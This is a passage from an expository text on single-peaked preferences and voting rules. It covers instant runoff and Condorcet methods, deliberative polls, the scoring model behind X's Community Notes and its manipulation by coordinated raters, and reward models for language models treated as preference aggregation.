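They recommend a rule that Maskin developed with Robinette. If there is a cycle, we count how many different rankings put each candidate first, ignoring any ranking that fewer than 5% of voters submit. A ballot that lists only one candidate counts as a separate ranking. We then drop the candidate with the lowest count. A centrist's supporters usually disagree about which extreme is worse, so the centrist tends to have a high count. In the manipulated Alaska election, Begich and Peltola each have three such rankings and Palin has two, so Palin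 is dropped. Begich then beats Peltola, and Peltola's supporters gain nothing from the manipulation.

This protection works only if preferences are close to single-peaked, and Foley and Maskin chose the 5% cutoff to fit data from Alaska and Maine. No rule for cycles can help if voters change who the Condorcet winner is. *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that Palin urged supporters to list only her, and 36% did. If about 8,500 more had done so, Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner. Many of those voters would have been worse off, since most Palin voters who gave a second choice preferred Begich to Peltola.

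### Why single peaks do not rescue instant runoff

Instant runoff can eliminate the median voter's favourite even if every ballot is single-peaked. Foley and Maskin illustrate this with a guess about how Ohio's 2022 Senate race would have gone if the retiring Republican senator Rob Portman had run as an independent against the Democrat Tim Ryan and the Republican JD Vance.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
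| 38% | Ryan, Portman, Vance |
| 7% | Portman, Ryan, Vance |
| 9% | Portman, Vance, Ryan |
| 46% | Vance, Portman, Ryan |

Portman beats Vance by 54% to 46% and Ryan by 62% to 38%. But he has only 16% of first choices, so instant runoff eliminates him and elects Vance. Single-peaked preferences do not prevent this. In Dasgupta and Maskin's framework, runoff voting and plurality rule, which elects the candidate with the most first choices, work well only if every three options include one that nobody ranks first. The single-peaked domain does not meet this condition because it allows any option to be first.

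Under instant runoff, voters can also get a result they prefer by not voting. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, point out that if 5,400 Alaskans who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had not voted, the count would have eliminated Palin first. Begich would then have beaten Peltola, the actual winner.

If preferences are single-peaked or single-crossing, voters cannot get a result they prefer by staying home under a rule that elects the Condorcet winner, as Mohsin (2026) explains in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*. If a wins and some voters who prefer b to a stay home, a's lead over b grows. Some option is still undefeated, but it cannot be b because a beats it.

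Graham-Squire and McCune conclude that instant runoff rarely goes wrong in practice. An earlier study of 147 American elections without a first-round majority found only one in which a Condorcet winner existed but lost under instant runoff, the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont. Foley and Maskin reply that such studies miss centrists like Portman, who do not run because they expect to lose.

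### Simulated elections and incomplete ballots

Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024), in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, used simulations to test whether electing the Condorcet winner would favour moderates. As McCune and colleagues describe the model, it places 100,000 voters for each state on a line according to how strongly people in a national survey identified with either party. It then picks four voters at random as candidates, and every voter ranks the four from nearest to farthest. Across 100,000 such elections per state, Condorcet winners were usually much closer to the median voter than instant-runoff winners.

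McCune and colleagues built a similar model from a survey question about ideology, then added complications to how voters behave. In one version, voters list only candidates within 0.26 of themselves on a line of length 1. The researchers chose this limit so that about a third of voters would list a single candidate, as in real elections. Another version also has voters abstain when no candidate is nearby, and adds uncertainty about where candidates stand. The table gives the winners' average distance from the median voter across all states, with four candidates and an electorate split into two opposing camps.

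| Voters' behaviour | Condorcet winner | Instant-runoff winner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ballots | 0.101 | 0.142 | 40.6% |
| Incomplete ballots | 0.144 | 0.148 | 2.8% |
| Incomplete ballots, abstention and uncertainty | 0.173 | 0.183 | 5.8% |

Incomplete ballots closed the gap mainly by making Condorcet winners more extreme, while instant-runoff winners hardly changed. A voter on the far left who lists only the nearest candidate no longer helps a centrist against someone on the far right.

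How seriously to take this depends on why voters leave candidates off their ballots, which McCune and colleagues do not claim to know. A far-left voter might still list the centrist to keep out the far-right candidate. When their model shortened ballots at random instead, the results of the two methods stayed further apart in Michigan, one of the states they examined closely. In the Alaska election, Begich was still the Condorcet winner even though 30% of voters listed only one candidate.

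In the version with all three complications, counting the District of Columbia as a state, Bucklin's method came closest to the median voter in 29 states, the Borda count in 21, and instant runoff in one. Bucklin's method adds second choices to first choices, then third choices, until a majority supports some candidate. However, those voters did not vote strategically, and the Borda count is easy to manipulate.

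Foley and Maskin suggest a ballot that might reduce the problem of incomplete rankings. A primary would select three finalists, and voters would then choose between the two candidates in each pair. Neither set of simulations tests this ballot or whether more centrists would run if they had a better chance of winning.

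## Deliberative polls: whether discussion creates an order

Some political theorists argue that discussing the options before a vote brings voters closer to a shared axis. Deliberative polls can test this. Organisers interview a random sample of the public and send the participants balanced briefing material. The participants then spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts and policymakers. Moderators try to involve everyone without steering the group towards or away from agreement. At the end of the weekend, the participants answer the original questions again.

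In 2002, 132 people from the area around New Haven, Connecticut, took part in a weekend poll on whether towns should share property tax revenue. They ranked four arrangements: full local control, voluntary agreements between towns, state incentives to share, and a state requirement to share. Before the weekend, 52% of them had preferences that were single-peaked along this order, and no other order fitted more people. Afterwards, the share for this order was 80%.

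### Thirteen issues, before and after

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, analysed this poll and eight others, covering thirteen issues in all. Six were for electricity companies in Texas and asked how to meet demand for power. Three of these also asked people to rank broader goals, such as low cost and a clean environment. The other issues were the future of the British monarchy, Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, and the size of New Haven's airport. As in the study of Irish ballots, the measure is the largest share of participants whose rankings are single-peaked along the same axis.

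This share rose by 10 percentage points on average. Nine of the thirteen changes were statistically significant by a rough test. No exact test is available because the best axis depends on the rankings and may change over the weekend.

List and colleagues expected discussion to matter less on issues that the public had already debated at length. They used their own judgment to sort the issues by salience, meaning how much attention each had received. They also gave participants factual quizzes and split each sample by score at the end of the weekend. The average score rose by 22 points out of 100.

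| Salience | Issues | Fit before | Fit after | Change, better informed | Change, less informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Texas power policies, revenue sharing) | 7 | 49% | 63% | +21 points | +13 points |
| Moderate (Texas power goals) | 3 | 31% | 42% | +13 points | +10 points |
| High (monarchy, republic, airport) | 3 | 75% | 74% | +8 points | −11 points |

The last two columns leave out three of the Texas polls, which had too few factual questions. On all ten remaining issues, the fit improved more among the better informed. Some of these people may have known a lot from the start, but List and colleagues report essentially the same results when they use the measured gain in knowledge instead.

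The starting levels are harder to compare than they appear in the table, because the high-salience issues had three options each and the others had four or five. Any ranking of three options without ties is single-peaked on four of the six possible axes. An average axis therefore fits two thirds of the voters, and the best axis must fit at least that many. This minimum is one third for four options and 13% for five. On a scale from 0 at the minimum to 1 for a perfect fit, the high-salience issues started at 0.27 and the low-salience ones at 0.23, which is weak evidence that public debate had already put preferences in order. The difference in how much they changed is more robust, with the low-salience issues gaining 0.21 on this scale and the high-salience ones losing 0.01.

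In Australia, discussion seems to have replaced one axis with another. At first, the best axis put a directly elected president between the Queen and a president appointed by parliament. After the weekend, the appointed president was in the middle. The fit rose from 79% to 88% among the better informed but fell from 86% to 68% among the less informed, many of whom still had preferences that fitted the old axis. Learning more about an issue can therefore make a group's preferences less single-peaked, at least while only some of its members have changed how they see it.

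### Forming a favourite

Part of the average rise occurred simply because more participants came to have a single favourite. In three of the Texas polls, only about two thirds of participants had one among the power policies before the weekend, and at least 95% had one afterwards. List and colleagues define single-peaked preferences so that someone without a single favourite cannot have them, but still include her in the total when they calculate the share that fits.

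Among participants with a favourite, the fit fell slightly in all three polls, from 63% to 58%, 58% to 54% and 55% to 51%. Across the thirteen issues, counting only these participants roughly halves the average rise, to about 5 points. Helping people form a preference is a benefit of discussion, but it is different from giving them a shared axis. Better-informed participants may also have been more likely to form a favourite, which could explain part of their larger gains.

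The New Haven result on revenue sharing still holds after the adjustment, with a rise from 57% to 82%. The fit still improves on the three sets of Texas goals and in two of the other Texas polls on policies.

All thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the weekend, so the polls do not show discussion removing a majority cycle among the top options. Discussion had a clearer effect on which option won, since the winner changed on eight issues.

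### Agreeing on the question but not the answer

The political theorist David Miller (1992), in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, argued that discussion tends to produce single-peaked preferences. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, used this idea to reconcile two traditions, one focused on the paradoxes of voting and the other on the promise of public reasoning. Their argument relies on List's (2002) distinction between substantive agreement, where people rank the options the same way, and "meta-agreement", where they agree on what the choice is about even if they want different outcomes.

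Discussion is supposed to lead from meta-agreement to single-peaked preferences in three steps, which List and colleagues illustrate with sources of electricity:

1. The participants come to see the choice as being about one issue, such as how to trade off cost against the environment.
2. They agree on where each option lies. Coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but dearer, and wind is cleaner and dearer still.
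3. Each participant decides which trade-off she likes best and ranks the other options lower the further they are from it in either direction.

Nobody then ranks gas last, which rules out a majority cycle among the three options. Dryzek and List expect discussion to bring about the first step because people who argue in public have to give reasons others can accept, which narrows the considerations that matter.

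The vote on revenue sharing fits this account well. Before the weekend, 43 people ranked local control first, 14 voluntary agreements, 48 incentives and 15 a requirement. Afterwards, the numbers were 23, 51, 44 and 12. Many more people now fitted the axis, but the chance that two randomly chosen participants shared a favourite barely changed, from 32% to 31%. Across all thirteen issues, this chance rose on only four and fell slightly on average. Growing agreement on a favourite therefore does not explain the improved fit.

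### How much agreement the theory needs

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, accept that discussion may make preferences more single-peaked, but they doubt that meta-agreement is the reason. They argue that each of the three steps requires more than it seems to.

If people cared only about productivity and agreed on how productive each option was, they would all rank the options the same way. For their rankings to differ, they need a second value, such as fairness. To put the options on one axis, they must also agree that more productive options are less fair. Ottonelli and Porello object that this requirement turns a difference of outlook into a conflict between two poles.

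The second step requires people to agree on facts and on what words mean. Many political disputes are about which policy would best achieve a shared goal, while others are about what the goal means. A policy of mandatory maternity leave may look egalitarian to one feminist and deeply unequal to another. People may find it easier to agree on an outcome than on how to describe the choice. Ottonelli and Porello point out that, in many countries, different kinds of feminists and liberals have supported gender quotas in the name of equality while meaning different things by it.

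The third step is supposed to follow from rationality. Jonathan Aldred objected in 2004 that someone might prefer both very short and very long hair to medium-length hair. The usual reply is that such a person cares about something other than length, such as looking fashionable, and so has not accepted the shared axis. Ottonelli and Porello find it troubling that a theory meant to respect disagreement would treat people as irrational if they accepted the axis but ranked the options in a way that didn't fit it.

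The reply about hair does not work in general. Suppose everyone agrees on the following scores out of ten.

| Option | Environment | Low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 0 | 10 |
| Gas | 2 | 2 |
| Wind | 10 | 0 |

The order of the options by cost is the exact reverse of their order by environmental merit, so the first two steps are complete. A participant who gives both values equal weight scores coal and wind at 5 and gas at 2. She considers only these two values and ranks gas last because it is a poor compromise between them. Someone who cares only about cost ranks wind last, and someone who cares only about the environment ranks coal last. Each option is last for somebody, so the preferences are not single-peaked on any axis.

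Majority rule still avoids cycles in this example. As the weight on the environment rises and the weight on low cost falls, the gain from choosing one option over another changes linearly, as the gain from a higher tax did with income. Participants ordered by this weight therefore have single-crossing preferences, so an odd number of them cannot produce a cycle if none is indifferent between two options. The two values don't need to be opposed. If the aim is to avoid cycles, this answers Ottonelli and Porello's objections to polarisation and to the third step. It does not answer their objection about facts, because participants must still agree on the scores. The argument also assumes that only two values matter.

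We cannot tell from the polls whether people followed the three steps. List and colleagues note that participants might instead copy the rankings of politicians they trust, whose preferences already fit an axis. They take the larger gains among better-informed participants as evidence that learning also contributed. But people who know more about an issue may also know more about politicians' positions on it.

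### Did discussion cause the change?

Most of the evidence compares the same people before and after the weekend, so other influences could have affected them in between. The Australian poll had a comparison group of 227 people who gave a first interview but did not take part. The Condorcet winner and the best axis both changed among participants, but neither changed in the comparison group. This is good evidence that the event altered opinions, but the overall fit got worse on this issue.

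The New Haven poll included an experiment that helps test whether discussion makes preferences more single-peaked. Half of the participants discussed the airport first and revenue sharing second, and the other half did the reverse. In each half, most or all of the movement toward single-peaked preferences on revenue sharing happened while that group was discussing it, so the briefing material or the news is unlikely to have caused it. This is the study's strongest evidence that discussion was the cause, though it comes from one issue and 132 people.

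Even if discussion is the cause, people may be conforming to one another instead of discovering a shared axis. Rafiee Rad and Roy's *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021) explores this possibility with a computer model. Simulated participants take turns announcing their rankings, and after each announcement the others may move their own rankings closer to it. They exchange no reasons and have no information about an axis. The group's rankings still tend to move closer to a version of single-peakedness that allows ties. But if participants are strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tends to create incoherent majority preferences instead of removing them.

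Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, used a similar model to study who has the most influence. In groups of 26 or more, the first speaker's original ranking was at least as close to the final majority ranking as anyone else's in about 36% of simulations. For people who neither spoke first nor had the most social influence, the figure was about 8%. The first speaker has this advantage because everyone else moves towards her ranking before they speak. The advantage often accompanied gains in structure, so a group may look more orderly partly because it followed whoever happened to start. The advantage was much smaller when participants gave their own views at least as much weight as anyone else's.

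In these simulations, participants usually reach identical or very similar rankings within a few rounds. In the real polls, people's favourites instead became slightly more varied on average. Conformity is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for the better fit, although participants in each small group may have influenced one another in different directions.

Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, built a model that comes closer to Dryzek and List's theory. Simulated voters change both their own views on policies and their beliefs about where candidates stand on them. Sahrani fitted the model to data from America in One Room, a US deliberative poll. Assuming that people trust better-informed participants more did not give the best match to the real changes of opinion. When Sahrani added meta-agreement to the model, majority cycles became rarer and preferences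 became more single-peaked. This shows that the mechanism can work under the model's assumptions, but these changes occurred among simulated voters, not the poll's participants.

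## Community Notes: one dimension estimated from ratings

Software can estimate a shared axis from people's behaviour, without any discussion among them. The social network X, formerly Twitter, does this to decide which corrections to show under misleading posts. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes on posts, and other volunteers rate each note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The programme began in the United States in 2021 as Birdwatch and went worldwide in 2023.

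### The scoring model

The algorithm converts the three ratings into 1, 0.5 and 0 and looks for the numbers that best predict them. Its prediction for rater u and note n is

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

X publishes the code, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains the terms:

- μ is a constant, which reflects how favourable ratings are in general.
- i_u is the rater term, which is higher for lenient raters.
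- i_n is the note term, which measures how helpful people find the note beyond what their leniency and viewpoints explain.
- f_u and f_n are the rater factor and the note factor, their positions on a line with zero as the midpoint. Their product raises the prediction if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

The algorithm uses no information about anyone's politics or the content of the notes. Raters who judge the same notes alike get similar factors, much as members of Congress who vote alike get similar ideal points.

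Suppose 80 left-wing raters (factor 1) and 20 right-wing raters (factor −1) judge the same two notes. The constant is 0.2, and all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0).

| | Average, left | Average, right | Average, all | Note term | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

Note A's term plus its factor must equal 0.8 to predict the left's ratings, and its term minus its factor must equal −0.2 to predict the right's. The term is therefore 0.3 and the factor 0.5. X requires a note term of at least 0.40, so it could show B but not A, although A has the higher average.

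The product accounts for the part of A's support that comes from which side its raters are on. The rest is the note term, which, added to the constant, gives the rating the model predicts from someone at zero. If another 80 left-wing raters called A helpful, its average rating would rise to 0.89, but its note term would still be 0.3.

The real algorithm also penalises large estimates, to limit the influence of a few ratings. It minimises the sum of the squared prediction errors, plus 0.15 times the squares of the constant and the rater and note terms, plus 0.03 times the squares of the factors. Because the first penalty is weighted five times as heavily, the model tends to explain support by viewpoint when quality would explain it equally well. In the example, penalties of realistic strength lower the note terms to about 0.27 for A and 0.44 for B, so the outcome is the same.

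### Why this is not the median rater's choice

Under the model, raters have single-crossing preferences, because the difference between a rater's predicted ratings of two notes changes linearly with her factor, just as the gain from a higher tax changed linearly with income.

X could therefore follow the median rater, but does not. In the example, she is on the left and prefers A. If 40% of each side called B "Helpful" and the rest called it "Somewhat Helpful", A would beat B by 48 to 20 in a direct vote, with 32 raters indifferent.

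Community Notes uses a line to discount agreement within a side, whereas the median voter theorem uses one to find a winner. Ranking notes by their note terms gives the ranking that the model predicts for a rater at zero, even if no rater is there. The position of zero depends on the ratings of all notes, so it hardly moves when many people from one side rate a particular note. Each note is also judged against a fixed standard rather than against other notes, so X may show none of the notes on a post.

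### The threshold and recent changes

Under the current rule, as Laprevotte (2026) describes it in *Needs More Ratings*, a note is rated "Helpful" if its note term is at least 0.40, its note factor lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes further checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. A note's status can change for two weeks after it is written and is then final. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note with a note term of −0.08 or less is rated "Not Helpful", and notes in between "need more ratings".

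The penalty on note terms makes the threshold depend on the number of ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it works like about nine extra ratings that pull the note term towards zero. If a note has k ratings, and they exceed what the rest of the model predicts by r on average, its note term is roughly

r × k / (k + 9).

With r at 0.5, a note needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. With ten ratings, r must be 0.76. A favourable rating can lower the score. If the constant is 0.2, a "Somewhat Helpful" rating from a neutral rater is 0.3 above the prediction for an average note, but it lowers the term of a note already at 0.40.

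Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed every check except the 0.40 threshold. About a third would reach the threshold if they received enough further ratings like those they already had, but many notes stop receiving ratings within a day or so. Since late 2025, X has also used a second, "Gaussian" model, which can approve notes with fewer ratings after the main model has assessed them. Since early 2025, a note also becomes "Not Helpful" if at least three raters on each side have judged it and both sides rate it poorly (Community Notes, *Update ranking-notes.md*, 2025).

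The biggest change is that AI now writes many of the notes. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025, and its own program, the Community Writer, is now the largest. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who belong to the Community Notes team, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in June 2026 the program wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI-written proposals and 30% had only human-written ones.

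Human raters still decide which notes appear, but their estimated positions now also affect which proposed notes are kept. A companion program counts a note's early ratings separately for raters with positive, neutral and negative factors, and deletes the note if it is unlikely to succeed. The Community Writer also skips many posts where it predicts no note will succeed. This saves volunteers' time, since its notes receive only 22% of all ratings, but it may steer the program away from the most divisive subjects.

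### One divide or two?

The estimated line corresponds to politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, refitted the model to 135 million ratings. They also estimated the political positions of X accounts from which members of parliament the accounts followed. In all 13 countries they compared, the factor matched the main political divide. In the United States, 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had factors on one side of zero, and 95% of notes on posts by Democratic members had factors on the other.

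There may be other divides besides the main one. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) gave each rater and note up to three factors and tested how well the model predicted held-back ratings. The typical error was 0.377 with no factors, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second factor reduced the error about a quarter as much as the first, and the third hardly reduced it at all.

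A second axis might only reflect the notes' topics. To check this, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions after excluding all notes on COVID-19 or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings on the two topics. Positions on the second axis improved the predictions more than positions on the first did. They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream media. The evidence for a second axis is good, but this interpretation is less certain, because they had no direct measure of trust and part of the axis may reflect region or language.

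A single line can hide this kind of disagreement. Suppose that on each political side, half the raters trust health agencies and rate a note on vaccines "Helpful", while the other half rate it "Not Helpful". Each side's ratings average 0.5. With the numbers from the earlier example, the note term is 0.3 and the factor is zero, the same as if everyone had rated the note "Somewhat Helpful".

Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically. X showed 71.5% of the least divisive fifth on the second axis, but only 11.7% of the most divisive fifth. Adding a second factor would not change this by itself, since these notes have low note terms in the two-factor model too. X would have to decide whether to require agreement across sides on both axes, which would be stricter than the present rule, or on either one, which would be looser.

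### Notes that never appear

X shows few of the notes that people propose. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that, up to March 2025, 12% were shown, 3% were rated "Not Helpful" and 85% remained undecided. Laprevotte gives a more recent figure of 9% shown, and reports that notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it.

Small language communities also have a shortage of raters. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X showed 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. Greek notes typically had half as many ratings, and after adjusting for this the Greek share rose to 11.7%. The shortage therefore seems to matter more for Greek notes than the pattern of disagreement among raters.

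X also shows a smaller share of the notes written on political disputes. During the 2024 US election, it showed 6.9% of election-related notes, compared with 14.7% of notes overall and 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. The gap between election-related notes and notes overall was in the same direction but smaller around elections in Britain, France and Germany. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that a rule requiring agreement across sides is bound to leave divisive content under-corrected. But their comparison does not measure accuracy, so election notes may also have been worse on average.

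Accurate notes can also fail to appear. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a case from June 2026, when posts claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. In fact, an automated news feed had added his votes a minute after those of some rivals. Volunteers and AI programs wrote 60 notes on 29 of these posts, and 51 of the notes corrected the claim. None of the 60 appeared, although the posts together had about 25 million views. Nearly all the notes had plenty of ratings but no consensus. If one side rejects a correction, a true note can get the same kind of score as note A.

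The notes that do appear seem reliable, at least on some subjects. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found that 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate.

### Gaming the line

Unlike the median rule, this method is not strategyproof. Since a rater's factor depends on her past ratings, she can acquire a right-wing factor by imitating right-wing users' ratings on notes she does not care about. If she then supports a left-wing note, the algorithm counts her support as agreement across sides. Laprevotte cites research showing that strategically placed accounts can exploit the algorithm by feigning agreement this way.

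Blocking a note may be easier than promoting one. In simulations, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the algorithm suppressed many helpful notes. According to Laprevotte, a coordinated 5–20% of raters was enough to suppress the notes they targeted. There are signs of this outside simulations too. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that X was displaying when a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate it as unhelpful. The note lost its status within about a day, though the timing alone does not prove that the campaign was the cause.

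X has added several defences. According to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), it looks for groups of accounts that rate together and holds some promising notes back to gather more ratings. Community Notes has also announced a check that compares a note's score with the score it gets from randomly sampled raters, who did not choose the note themselves. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) object that once the model has accounted for viewpoint, it gives all raters equal influence on its estimate of a note's quality. They propose estimating each rater's reliability, but still place viewpoints on a single line.

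### Polis: a map with groups

Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, also looks for agreement among people who usually disagree, but it maps them in two dimensions instead of one. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The software uses these votes to place participants on the map and to group those who voted alike.

To find common ground, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies these shares together. A large group therefore has no more weight than a small one. With two groups, a statement with 60% support in both scores 0.36, while one with 95% support in one group and 20% in the other scores 0.19. In the vaccine example, such a map could separate people who trust health agencies from those who do not, a division that the single line does not show. The note would still get a low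 score, because some groups would reject it.

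## Reward models: inferring or imposing structure on users

Developers of AI chatbots also collect many people's judgments of short texts, but their standard method ignores differences between the people. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to write by predicting text. Developers show people a question with two answers and ask which is better. They use these comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, while keeping it fairly close to its original behaviour.

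The usual formula for the scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers score r and s, the predicted share of people who prefer the first is

1 / (1 + e^(s − r)).

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training sets the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Since each answer has only one score, the model ranks the answers the same way for everyone. If 27% of people choose the lower-scoring answer, the model treats their choices as noise.

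### The voting rule inside a reward model

When people's preferences differ, fitting a single score to each answer amounts to a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains why this rule resembles the Borda count. Suppose developers have unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score. An answer's win rate is the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn rival. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, since otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. The predicted win rate is the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so answers with higher win rates have higher scores. If all answers are equally common, win rates give the same ranking as Borda points. Real reward models only approximate this, because they must estimate the scores of new answers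 from limited data.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the same pattern as the earlier five-voter example of the Borda count. Two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the Condorcet winner, but red has the most Borda points, so a reward model favours red. These preferences are both single-peaked, with red in the middle, and single-crossing. A reward model can therefore fail to choose the median user's favourite even when users' preferences have both kinds of structure.

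The result also depends on which answers people compare. If we count two copies of the same answer as a tie, red scores higher than blue only when green makes up more than a fifth of the answers. Language models often produce many versions of one answer, so how often an answer appears can determine which of the others wins, even if it is nobody's favourite.

Some developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which would favour blue. But *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores can represent all the majority preferences if and only if there is no cycle. It also proves that with at least three people, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers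 grows. This second proof assumes that every ranking has some chance of occurring, whereas domain restrictions rule out some rankings.

### Letting users differ

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) adapts Coombs's idea of an ideal point. In one version of the model, a neural network places answers and users in the same space, and an answer's reward falls with its distance from the user's point. To reduce the data needed, the model builds each user's point from a few prototypes that all users share.

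If the space is a line, users' preferences are both single-peaked and single-crossing, so the median user's favourite beats every other answer. On a plane, three users at the corners of a triangle can produce a majority cycle, as in the example of the three villages choosing a site for a clinic.

A factor model instead scores each answer on several features and gives each user a weight for each feature. A user's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of its scores. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) both use factor models whose features are learned from data. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the features, and its labels included "Informal vs. Formal".

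A factor model can have many features and still give single-crossing preferences. Suppose the users' weights lie on a straight line, so that a user at position t gives feature j the weight a_j + b_j t. Let d_j be the difference between two answers on that feature. With k features, her gain from choosing the first answer over the second is

(a_1 d_1 + … + a_k d_k) + t (b_1 d_1 + … + b_k d_k).

As with income tax, this changes linearly along the line, so preferences are single-crossing. If the number of users is odd and nobody is indifferent, the majority's ranking is the same as the median user's. Her position doesn't depend on the question, so the same user is decisive on every topic.

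In Bose and colleagues' model, each user's weights are at least zero and add up to one. With two features, the weights therefore always lie on a line. With three they can fill a triangle, and a cycle is possible. Suppose three answers have these scores:

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Condorcet's rankings arise when a user who cares only about accuracy ranks the answers abc, one who cares only about brevity ranks them bca, and one who cares only about warmth ranks them cab.

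### How many dimensions fit the data

Researchers usually compare these models by how many held-out choices they predict correctly. The choices often come from comparisons of Reddit post summaries or from PRISM, a collection of conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models.

| Study and data | One score for everyone | Users may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 59.3% | 59.7% (5 prototypes), 59.5% (10) |
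| Bose and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| Bose and colleagues, PRISM | 62.5% | 71.0% |

The first row shows almost no sign that users differ. Chen and colleagues suspect that the data collection removed the differences, since the organisers gave people a strict rubric and kept only those who agreed well enough with the organisers' own answers. Bose and colleagues did find a modest difference among the 40 most active of these workers. The gain on PRISM is larger, although the model learned each user's weights from only about four comparisons.

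These gains show that users differ, but they don't show how many dimensions their differences have. Bose and colleagues tried between two and 50 features and kept the number that worked best on held-out data. Shenfeld and colleagues found that accuracy on PRISM questions improved little beyond six features. However, language models simulating users supplied many of the judgments, so six features may fit the simulated users better than real ones.

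*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) analyses people's answers to the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. It assumes that each choice came from one of several complete rankings, and estimates their effective number at about 2.6. Any two rankings are single-crossing, but three may form Condorcet's trio, so this estimate does not show whether the rankings fit on one line.

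The largest survey suggests that people's preferences vary along at least two dimensions. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers that reflected different values. One axis ran from traditional to secular values, and the other from security to self-expression. In every country, each of the four combinations included a substantial share of people. But each person made only about 14 relevant choices, so chance would have spread people across the combinations somewhat even if a single dimension had been enough to describe their preferences. The researchers also chose the two axes beforehand, so the survey could not reveal a third.

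### Testing for a single line

Most data sets cannot show that any individual user's preferences are not single-peaked on a given axis. If a user compares two answers to a question, the one she picks could be her favourite, and every axis allows a single-peaked ranking with that answer on top. The same is true if she picks the best of four answers.

The combined choices of many users can rule out an axis. A majority cycle does so, provided that the sample is large enough to exclude chance. Some results without a cycle do too. Suppose 70% of users prefer a to b, 70% prefer b to c, and 55% prefer a to c. With three options, single-peakedness requires that nobody rank the middle one last:

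- If b is in the middle, everyone who prefers a to b must also prefer a to c. That is at least 70%, not 55%.
- If a is in the middle, everyone who prefers b to c must also prefer a to c, which again gives at least 70%.
- If c is in the middle, everyone who prefers a to c must also prefer c to b. That would be at least 55%, but only 30% prefer c to b.

No axis fits, although a beats both rivals. This argument assumes that people choose without error, which they don't.

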